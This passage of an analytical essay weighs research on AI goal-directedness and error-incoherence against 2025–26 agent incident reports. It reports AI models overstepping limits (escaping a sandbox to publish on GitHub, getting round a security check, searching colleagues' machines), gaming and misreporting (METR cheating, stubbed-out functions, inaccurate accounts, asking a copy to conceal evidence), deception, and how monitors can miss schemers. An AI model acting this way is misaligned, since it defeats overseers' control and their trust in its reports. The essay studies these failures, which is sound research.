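Both models would get the same mark on an exam. Asking model A again would not help, but the most common of many answers from model B will nearly always be right. Error-incoherence does not measure randomness alone. A model that guesses completely at random would have an error-incoherence of only 50%, because its average answer is also far from the truth.

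Hägele and colleagues used four kinds of task:

| Task | What the model does | What counts as error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | Distance from the right option |
| SWE-bench | Fixes reported faults in real software, using tools | Failed unit tests (automatic checks of the code) |
| Safety questions | Says, for example, whether it would accept changes to its training objective | Distance from the intended option |
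| Artificial optimiser | Imitates a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface | Distance from the lowest point |

The researchers also put some safety questions in an open-ended form. For these, they measured only how much the answers varied, because there is no single right answer.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. For the artificial optimiser, they trained small transformers. They collected at least 30 samples per question in nearly all the experiments. On the knowledge tests, these were three answers after each of ten different sets of example questions.

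### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

On every kind of task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, when the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. Larger Qwen3 models did better on GPQA than smaller ones, but as reasoning got longer, errors became less consistent at nearly the same rate in all of them.

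Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The two groups had similar accuracy, but the longer samples had clearly higher error-incoherence. The same was true on SWE-bench when they split the samples by number of actions.

By contrast, when the researchers increased the reasoning budget, a setting that developers provide for requesting more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to go back and correct mistakes. A model that reasons at length without being asked to may instead be stuck.

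On a pass/fail test, error-incoherence equals the model's chance of passing. If a model passes with probability p, then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p) and error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore gets a higher error-incoherence than one that passes 10% of the time, although we wouldn't normally call its behavior more chaotic. This probably doesn't explain the SWE-bench results, where error-incoherence rose on longer tasks. If models pass fewer tests on those tasks, this effect alone would tend to lower it.

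The effect of model size on error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 while variance falls from 0.30 to 0.15, total error falls by two thirds but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

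The artificial optimiser showed the same pattern more clearly. The researchers trained transformers on the steps of a program that always moves downhill, then let each transformer continue from its own steps. Larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance. They learned the target before they learned to reach it reliably, even though they were trained only to imitate a program that pursues one objective.

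Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence, as the theory predicts. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If model B's answers were averaged in groups of ten, its variance would fall from 0.67 to 0.07 and its error-incoherence from 67% to 17%. Averaging requires repeated attempts, so a laboratory agent can use it when proposing experiments but not when running one on the last tissue sample.

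### Objections and replies

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the study's use of the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't stick to a purpose. The study measures only the make-up of a model's errors, so a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A member of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", while the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses only "incoherence".

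The measure also leaves out successes, which matters a great deal for Gillen and Barnett's argument. Suppose an AI completes 99 of 100 research projects and ruins the other in a different way each time it tries. Nearly all of its error on that project could come from variance, but the AI is still strongly goal-directed in the behavioural sense. Sohl-Dickstein said in a reply to RobertM that the measure is separate from how often a model fails and how consistent its successful runs are. He expects smarter models to get better at achieving the outcomes they were trained for, and is asking what their remaining failures will look like.

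RobertM doubts that the answer is reassuring. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes its error-incoherence at least 99.9%, and asks why this should mean that it won't pursue goals against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goals would tend to differ between copies of the model and over time. This argument is reasonable for standing goals, because a model whose unwanted behaviour changes from run to run is unlikely to have a single goal behind that behaviour in every run.

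They also disagree about deception. RobertM says the study assumes away models that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But a schemer that behaved perfectly during tests and waited for a better opportunity would add nothing to the bias or variance measured in those tests, so the measure would not detect it.

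RobertM points out that error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein instead counts three main settings and says that two show a robust rise with intelligence. However, one of these two is the artificial optimiser, and the other is a survey in which some people ranked humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The evidence that size makes language models' errors less consistent on ordinary tasks is therefore weak, but Sohl-Dickstein's claim that size doesn't reliably make them more consistent is better supported.

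*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different problem with the finding about length. It argues that dividing the samples at the median length may not separate the effect of length from the nature of the questions. A short chain of plausible reasoning might support only one or two of the options, while a long chain could support any of them. Longer samples would then contain more varied answers whichever model wrote them. This is a good objection to the claim that long reasoning makes models inconsistent. It is less damaging to the prediction that errors on long tasks will be inconsistent, which only requires length and inconsistency to be correlated.

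Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted, but they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. In their blog post, they therefore recommend relatively more work on badly chosen training goals. Hobbhahn's stock trader fits this pattern, since breaking the law whenever it is profitable is a consistent error.

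The frontier models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and there don't seem to be any published replications on 2026 models. Sohl-Dickstein thinks trends like these often extrapolate from small systems to much more capable ones, and trusts them more than thought experiments. But the trend with size is mixed even within the study, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

One participant in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks the experiments don't address the original argument, which links coherence to the ability to plan, carry out plans and adapt, regardless of what current models are like. To do anything useful, the AI geniuses in a data centre would have to work together on long projects. Another participant says that Google is far more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. A large system can waste much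 of its effort on internal conflict and still steer the world more effectively than a small, coherent one. The hot mess theory is therefore compatible with the claim that hard tasks require behavioural goal-directedness.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested directly whether models do their best at a goal that somebody gives them. Their measure compares three levels of performance:

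goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly at the task, and 0 means it did no better than acting at random.

In one task, the model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for a single measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

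Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, and the model could reach 16.2 cm, judging by a separate test of how well it estimates heights. If its towers average 15.6 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that estimates heights poorly could score higher while building shorter towers.

In other tasks, the model had to work out how to divide blocks into two towers of similar height and then build them. To imitate setbacks, the researchers replaced 20% of the model's building actions with random ones, and 20% of the time they added an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia to the information it was given. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

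Most of the models performed below their abilities, though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The shortfall was particularly clear when the models had to gather information. Models that could estimate a height well when that was the only task often took too few measurements when the estimate was one step in building a tower. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

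Everitt and colleagues read this as a lack of motivation, but combining several skills could be a separate ability. Someone who can juggle and can ride a bicycle may be unable to do both at once, however motivated they are. The results partly weaken this objection, since a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its plain performance. The researchers also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of these runs came from smaller models, and excluding them may have made those models look more persistent than they were. Models that reason before answering were hard to test systematically because they often invented the environment's responses. The results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of model that developers now use for long tasks.

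### Distraction and goal drift

Arghal and colleagues tested the model's behaviour in mazes as well as probing its internal activity. The mazes were grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares with different numbers of walls. The model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on familiar layouts.

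When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, so it could pursue one thing in order to get another. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key about 67% of the time.

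The model may have made these useless detours because it had learned from text to collect keys, which are usually worth having in games and puzzles. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the model wanted keys, which the detours alone might suggest. The detours seldom stopped it from reaching the goal, so its behaviour was goal-directed, with a bias towards collecting keys.

Over a longer run, a distraction can replace an agent's original goal, a change researchers call goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model they tested drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the most difficult setting. Drift correlated with a growing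 tendency to copy earlier patterns as the text got longer.

This suggests that an agent's recent behaviour can lead it away from its instructions. After 50 steps on a side task, an agent may continue the task at step 51 because that is the natural way to continue the text. It might then seem to have acquired a new goal when it is only continuing the pattern of its earlier steps.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues found. On this view, a model reads the goal early on, but after thousands of tokens the goal no longer affects its decisions. The other two failures, not looking for information the model needs and weighing its values wrongly, should depend less on length. To test for lost instructions, the post proposes repeating the goal just before the decision where the model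 went wrong. If the model then chooses correctly, it had lost track of the goal rather than adopted a different one. The post reports no results from this test.

If reminders fix most failures, software that keeps showing a model its goal may be enough for long projects. That would weaken the argument that such projects require standing goals.

### Time horizons and messy tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before models start to fail. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts each model's success rate from those times. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length here means human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

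In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't consider its June estimates robust either, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models, had cheated.

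A 16-hour horizon is far shorter than a project like curing cancer. Suppose a model has a constant risk of fatal error and completes 16-hour tasks half the time. It would complete a 160-hour task only about once in 1,000 attempts, because 0.5^10 is roughly 0.001. To do much better, it has to notice and correct its mistakes so that fewer are fatal. Hägele and colleagues likewise expect variance to build up over a run unless something corrects it. A model that keeps recovering from its errors and returning to the task meets Soares's behavioural definition of goal-directedness, so a rapidly growing horizon is some evidence that models are becoming more goal-directed in that sense.

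But a long task, such as the Towers of Hanoi, may be neither novel nor diverse. METR's messiness ratings come closer to measuring these properties. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives each task one point for each of 16 features that make real work messy, including a changing environment, limited resources, irreversible mistakes, a need to seek out information, and a novel situation.

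Models did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But models improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks.

The tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 points and none scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The ratings also combine features that matter differently for Gillen and Barnett's argument. A task with limited resources and no automatic checks could get the same score as one that puts the model in a novel situation. A fall in success also doesn't show whether a model lost its goal, lacked a skill or never found the information it needed.

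Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to using human completion time because it mixes the difficulty of a task with differences in people's ability. They instead count the distinct steps in a task, treating a series of clicks with one purpose as a single step. Even in software engineering, where agents do comparatively well, success rates fall sharply as the number of steps rises. They admit that their count leaves out how much the steps depend on each other and how much the environment changes. These omissions matter because Gillen and Barnett's argument relies heavily on surprises that force an AI to change its plans.

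Their survey of 43 benchmarks for AI agents shows that task diversity has been measured very little. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Only 1.4% of the test examples involve management, though about 88% of management work is digital. Only 8.5% of the examples span more than three fields of work, and 27% need only one skill. Agents also do relatively badly at coordinating with others, which a rocket designer would have to do constantly. Any evidence that agents lose direction on diverse tasks therefore comes from a small and unrepresentative sample of such tasks.

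### Disputed definitions of goal and agent

Rajcic and Søgaard think that measures of goal-directedness have a deeper problem than the narrowness of their tests. Before anyone can measure how strongly a mouse pursues cheese, they have to decide what counts as pursuing cheese. The mouse might want this particular piece, any cheese, or any food, and it might want it now or be happy to have it tomorrow. These goals could all predict the same path through a maze but different behaviour elsewhere.

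It is also hard to identify a language model's goal. If a model edits a program until the tests pass, its goal might be to produce working software, pass the tests or end the conversation. Hubinger and colleagues used their red doors example to show this problem in training, and it affects measurement too. A researcher can separate some of the possibilities, for instance by giving the model a faulty test and checking whether it reports the fault. But every experiment leaves finer distinctions untested, and no list of possible goals is complete.

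Researchers also choose where to draw the boundary of the agent. Many measures treat a model as one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond to it strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem by putting a second mouse in the maze. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This is a serious limitation for measures meant for hard tasks, because large projects involve many suppliers, colleagues and rivals.

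They accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory fix some problems with earlier measures, because it separates a lack of ability from a lack of effort. They are more sceptical about looking for goals inside a model, since different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

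That experiment is weak evidence against the best studies of networks' internals. Raw weights are very hard to interpret, partly because networks with different weights can do the same thing. The Sokoban study looked at one network's activity during play, so its result doesn't depend on networks all encoding goals in the same way.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations with other agents, and recording features such as persistence without first assuming a goal. This would help with diverse tasks, though researchers would still have to decide what the agent is persisting at. Existing measures are still useful despite their scepticism. Once researchers specify a goal and a range of situations, they can test whether one model reaches the goal more reliably than another, whether distractions divert it, and whether reminders bring it back. Anyone who prefers a different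 description of the goal can test the predictions that follow from that description. To look for a standing goal, researchers can replace a model's instructions halfway through a long task and measure how long the old goal continues to affect its choices.

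## What long-running AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Agents that do real work for days meet obstacles nobody planned for, and people often give them new instructions along the way. Developers published several accounts of such work in 2026. These accounts are less controlled than experiments, but they give some idea of whether agents keep pursuing an outcome when they meet unforeseen obstacles, and whether they also try to get past obstacles that people put there on purpose.

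### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The language Rust catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. In May 2026, Sumner had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that after 11 days the new version passed every existing test on all six platforms.

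He used about 50 "workflows", which are loops that assign tasks to copies of the model. Up to 64 copies worked at once. In a typical loop, one copy changed the code, two others looked for reasons the change was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

| Decision or job | Who or what did it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the goal | Sumner |
| Choosing the method (translate everything at once and change as little as possible) | Sumner |
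| Writing the translation rules | Claude, after about three hours of discussion with Sumner, who read the result |
| Dividing the work | Sumner chose the stages; lists of files, compiler errors and failing tests supplied the individual tasks |
| Writing and correcting the code | Claude |
| Judging success | The compiler, the test suite and copies of Claude acting as reviewers; Sumner checked that the tests really ran |
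| Changing course after failures | Sumner, who told Claude how to edit the workflows |
| Accepting the result | Sumner |

Claude did nearly all of the labour but only a small part of the steering. It overcame a huge number of obstacles, including about 16,000 compiler errors at one stage, and the number of failing test files later fell from 972 to 23 in two days. But obstacles like these come with a description of what is wrong and a quick way to check the fix. Sumner dealt with the larger surprises. Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude that shared a folder began to undo each other's work, so he had the workflow forbid the commands responsible. Later, the tests filled the disk and crashed the machine several times.

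In one false start, the agents pursued the outcome as Sumner had worded it. He asked for every package to compile, and Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins. It also started writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner then changed one prompt, telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and that was enough to stop both habits within a few hours.

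Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, which would make the port roughly 33 times as fast. That is slightly above the 30-fold speed-up at which Gillen and Barnett expected close supervision to become impractical. The agents saved a change every two and a half minutes on average, so one person couldn't have judged each one. Sumner read part of the output and, when he found a mistake, corrected the workflow that had produced it rather than the code. He could work this way because Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make over a million separate checks, whereas cancer researchers have no comparable tests.

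The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an agent used a temporary value and left a comment about replacing it at a later stage. Nobody did, and Bun's limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. An agent responsible for the whole outcome might have gone back and replaced the value, but each copy of Claude worked on only a small piece.

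The combination of Sumner, the workflows, the tests and the model was clearly goal-directed in the behavioural sense. The port also shows that people can use a model to do a very large amount of engineering while doing most of the steering themselves, provided they already have a good way to recognise success. The port is weak evidence about hard tasks, because porting code involves little novelty.

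Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is a company's report on its own model. Willison (2026) independently checked the claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, runs on the Rust version of Bun. In his copy of Claude Code, he found a Bun version number that hadn't yet been formally released, which suggests that the claim is true. This check doesn't verify Sumner's account of who made which decision.

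### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Sumner's agents did short jobs and were corrected often. The OpenAI model that disproved one of Erdős's conjectures was instead designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company began using the model internally on a limited scale.

In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's own instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The environment was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour getting past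 the restrictions and then published its result.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and nobody could undo the disclosure. Six later record-breaking entries cited it. One entry that built on it came from a rival company's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Very little harm seems to have resulted.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. A security check blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the check. It described the workaround openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, so this was very unlikely to be an accident, but the model doesn't seem to have had a secret plan either.

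OpenAI suspended access and changed its safeguards. Its new monitor checks a whole series of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a result nobody would approve. The company now asks what outcome the actions are directed at, which is close to Dennett's reason for ascribing goals to a system.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This gives some support to the earlier suggestion that many failures on long tasks come from forgotten instructions rather than new goals. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say whether the model had forgotten about Slack when it posted to GitHub.

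When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, the monitor caught many more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones that the company judged minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began searching other machines for no good reason, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to enter. In another, the model's commands kept hanging, and it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop. Both look like clumsy reactions to an obstacle and don't seem to have served any further aim.

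OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because of randomness and because the replay doesn't perfectly recreate the original conditions. As with the errors in the Hot Mess study, a lot of variation would be evidence against the model having a single stable goal, but OpenAI doesn't report how much the behaviour varied.

### Cheating and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

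METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got very different results depending on how it scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

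| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both use the same runs. In the lowest, a run counts as a success only if the model solved the task within the rules, while in the highest, any passing score counts. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore much more reliable at getting a passing score than at doing what the task's designers intended. This illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the result depends on which goal the researchers assign to the model.

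Every run METR had collected on several of its most informative long tasks involved cheating, so leaving out the cheating attempts left it with no data for those tasks. The model may cheat when honest work gets too hard, although long tasks may also just contain more opportunities to cheat. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust and thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

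METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also reports, based on incidents OpenAI had shared, that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and disclosed this. If later models misbehave much less visibly, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer reported incidents therefore wouldn't by themselves show that agents had become better at respecting limits.

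In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

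OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company had seen what it considered high levels of deception, and the model would go beyond the original request without checking back. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

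Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is complete. But it could carry on without asking for permission and use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

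This fits Gillen and Barnett's expectation about unintended obstacles, because both kinds of behaviour increased in the same model. However, OpenAI has not given rates for either, and it still has to investigate why the model got worse at staying within limits.

Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that more capable models don't have to go beyond what they're authorised to do more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without the released product's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, did so in none.

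According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI's own test of overstepping ranked the two models in the opposite order. One possible reason is that OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure and may have trained the newer model on situations like those in its test. Whatever the reason, the 0% figure is poor evidence that GPT-6 Astra respects limits in general.

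### Why agents overstepped

This is partly because long tasks require persistence. OpenAI reports that its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into restrictions. Such a model is safer in that situation, but it would also give up on problems that take many failed attempts. The long-horizon model kept trying, which probably helped it with difficult mathematics.

The task didn't require the post to GitHub. A public submission was necessary to enter the contest, not to find a better way to train the network, and the people who assigned the work had asked only for a message on Slack. In Sumner's account, Claude's agents also finished a large job without doing anything similar, though their tasks were short and he was watching closely. Even if long tasks require persistence, it doesn't follow that agents must ignore limits to complete them.

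Outcome-based training could explain why the two tend to go together. Suppose an agent gets past a block during training and then produces a high-scoring result. Unless the grader penalises how the agent got there, training will make that behaviour more likely, whether the block was a software fault or a security rule. Mint describes a case in September 2026 where this could have happened. An OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the chatbot had improved the agent's score and nobody had noticed, training would have rewarded the agent for breaking the rule.

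Some evidence suggests that changes in training can reduce overstepping. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and attributes its better alignment to changes ranging from the original training data to the grading of reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the grading contributed. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Such an investigation would test the effect of training much better than comparing two finished models.

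Unclear instructions are a third possible explanation, and they fit Claude's empty stand-ins best, because "make it compile" leaves open what the code should do afterwards. In the GitHub case, the model had two conflicting instructions. But OpenAI says that earlier models gave up on the public submission, which suggests that they had also tried to make it. If so, the new model understood its instructions much as its predecessors did and differed mainly in how long it kept trying. A careful employee would also have taken the blocked access as a strong hint about which instruction had priority.

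Ambiguity hardly explains the attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, because the model wrote that it was getting round a security check. Ambiguity may explain some of the cheating that METR found, but not the attempts to conceal misbehaviour.

The best explanation is probably that training for results made these models persistent without making them equally careful about limits. Conflicting instructions then led one of them to persist in something unwanted. This is a guess, because the companies have published little about how they trained the models.

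### Over-persistence and standing goals

Over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its assigned task, is different from having a standing goal. It can do just as much damage while the agent is running, but people can deal with it by ending or rewording the task.

None of these cases clearly shows a standing goal. The long-horizon model posted to GitHub because it was following the contest's instructions, and it looked for private solutions to a problem someone had told it to solve. GPT-6.1 Astra carried on with its assigned work when it should have asked first. No one has reported that any of these models continued after the task was over or returned to an old aim in an unrelated conversation.

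The Bun port is mild evidence that the model Sumner used has no standing goals. Some copies of the model wrote code and others looked for reasons to reject it, depending on the job they were given. Sumner says the Claude that writes the code "wants the code to get accepted" while the Claude that reviews it wants to find problems. If "wants" is the right word, the wants came from the prompts. This is what we would expect from a goal-conditioned system as Christiano describes it. However, both jobs served the same project, and nobody gave the agents a reason to resist either one.

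The attempts to have another copy conceal misbehaviour come closest to a standing goal. Avoiding detection could be useful in almost any context, and a model that consistently tried to protect itself or its copies would be pursuing a goal its users hadn't assigned. But a model might also hide misbehaviour just to get its current task accepted. METR's short description doesn't show which explanation is right.

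A better test would be to change an over-persistent agent's instructions partway through its task. If the long-horizon model had a standing goal of publishing its work, and someone had told it after half an hour to forget about GitHub, it would have looked for another way to publish. OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and let the user decide whether to continue, so the company may already be collecting evidence of this kind. OpenAI says it hasn't observed any serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That is slightly reassuring, but the period was short and use was limited, and a user who lets the agent continue learns nothing about how it would respond to a new goal.

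### Selection, self-reporting and the lack of a comparison group

Companies publish incidents because they are striking, and they rarely report how many runs went normally. OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model doesn't include the total number of runs, so the model could have overstepped in one long run in ten, which would be a serious tendency, or in one in 10,000, which most users would never see. Reports of successes are selective too. Sumner planned to spend a week on a test he didn't expect to work, and he might never have written about it if it had failed.

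Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that built the models. They have the best access to what happened, but they decide which incidents to describe and in how much detail. For example, OpenAI's account of the long-horizon model comes with an explanation of how well the new safeguards work. Outside investigators have to rely on these companies for access to private records.

Above all, there is no comparison group. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers could give the same long task, with the same limits, to versions of one model that differ only in whether their training penalised overstepping. They could then repeat the experiment with clear and with conflicting instructions. If every version that finished the task also broke the limits, this would support the view that the task requires breaking them. If only some did, the training or the instructions would be the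 more likely cause. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra is the closest to such an experiment, but those models differ in many other ways.

The tasks would also have to be harder, in Gillen and Barnett's sense. The port had an old program to copy, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with automatic scoring. Even the NanoGPT contest, where the model found something new, involves one field and gives a clear numerical result after each attempt.
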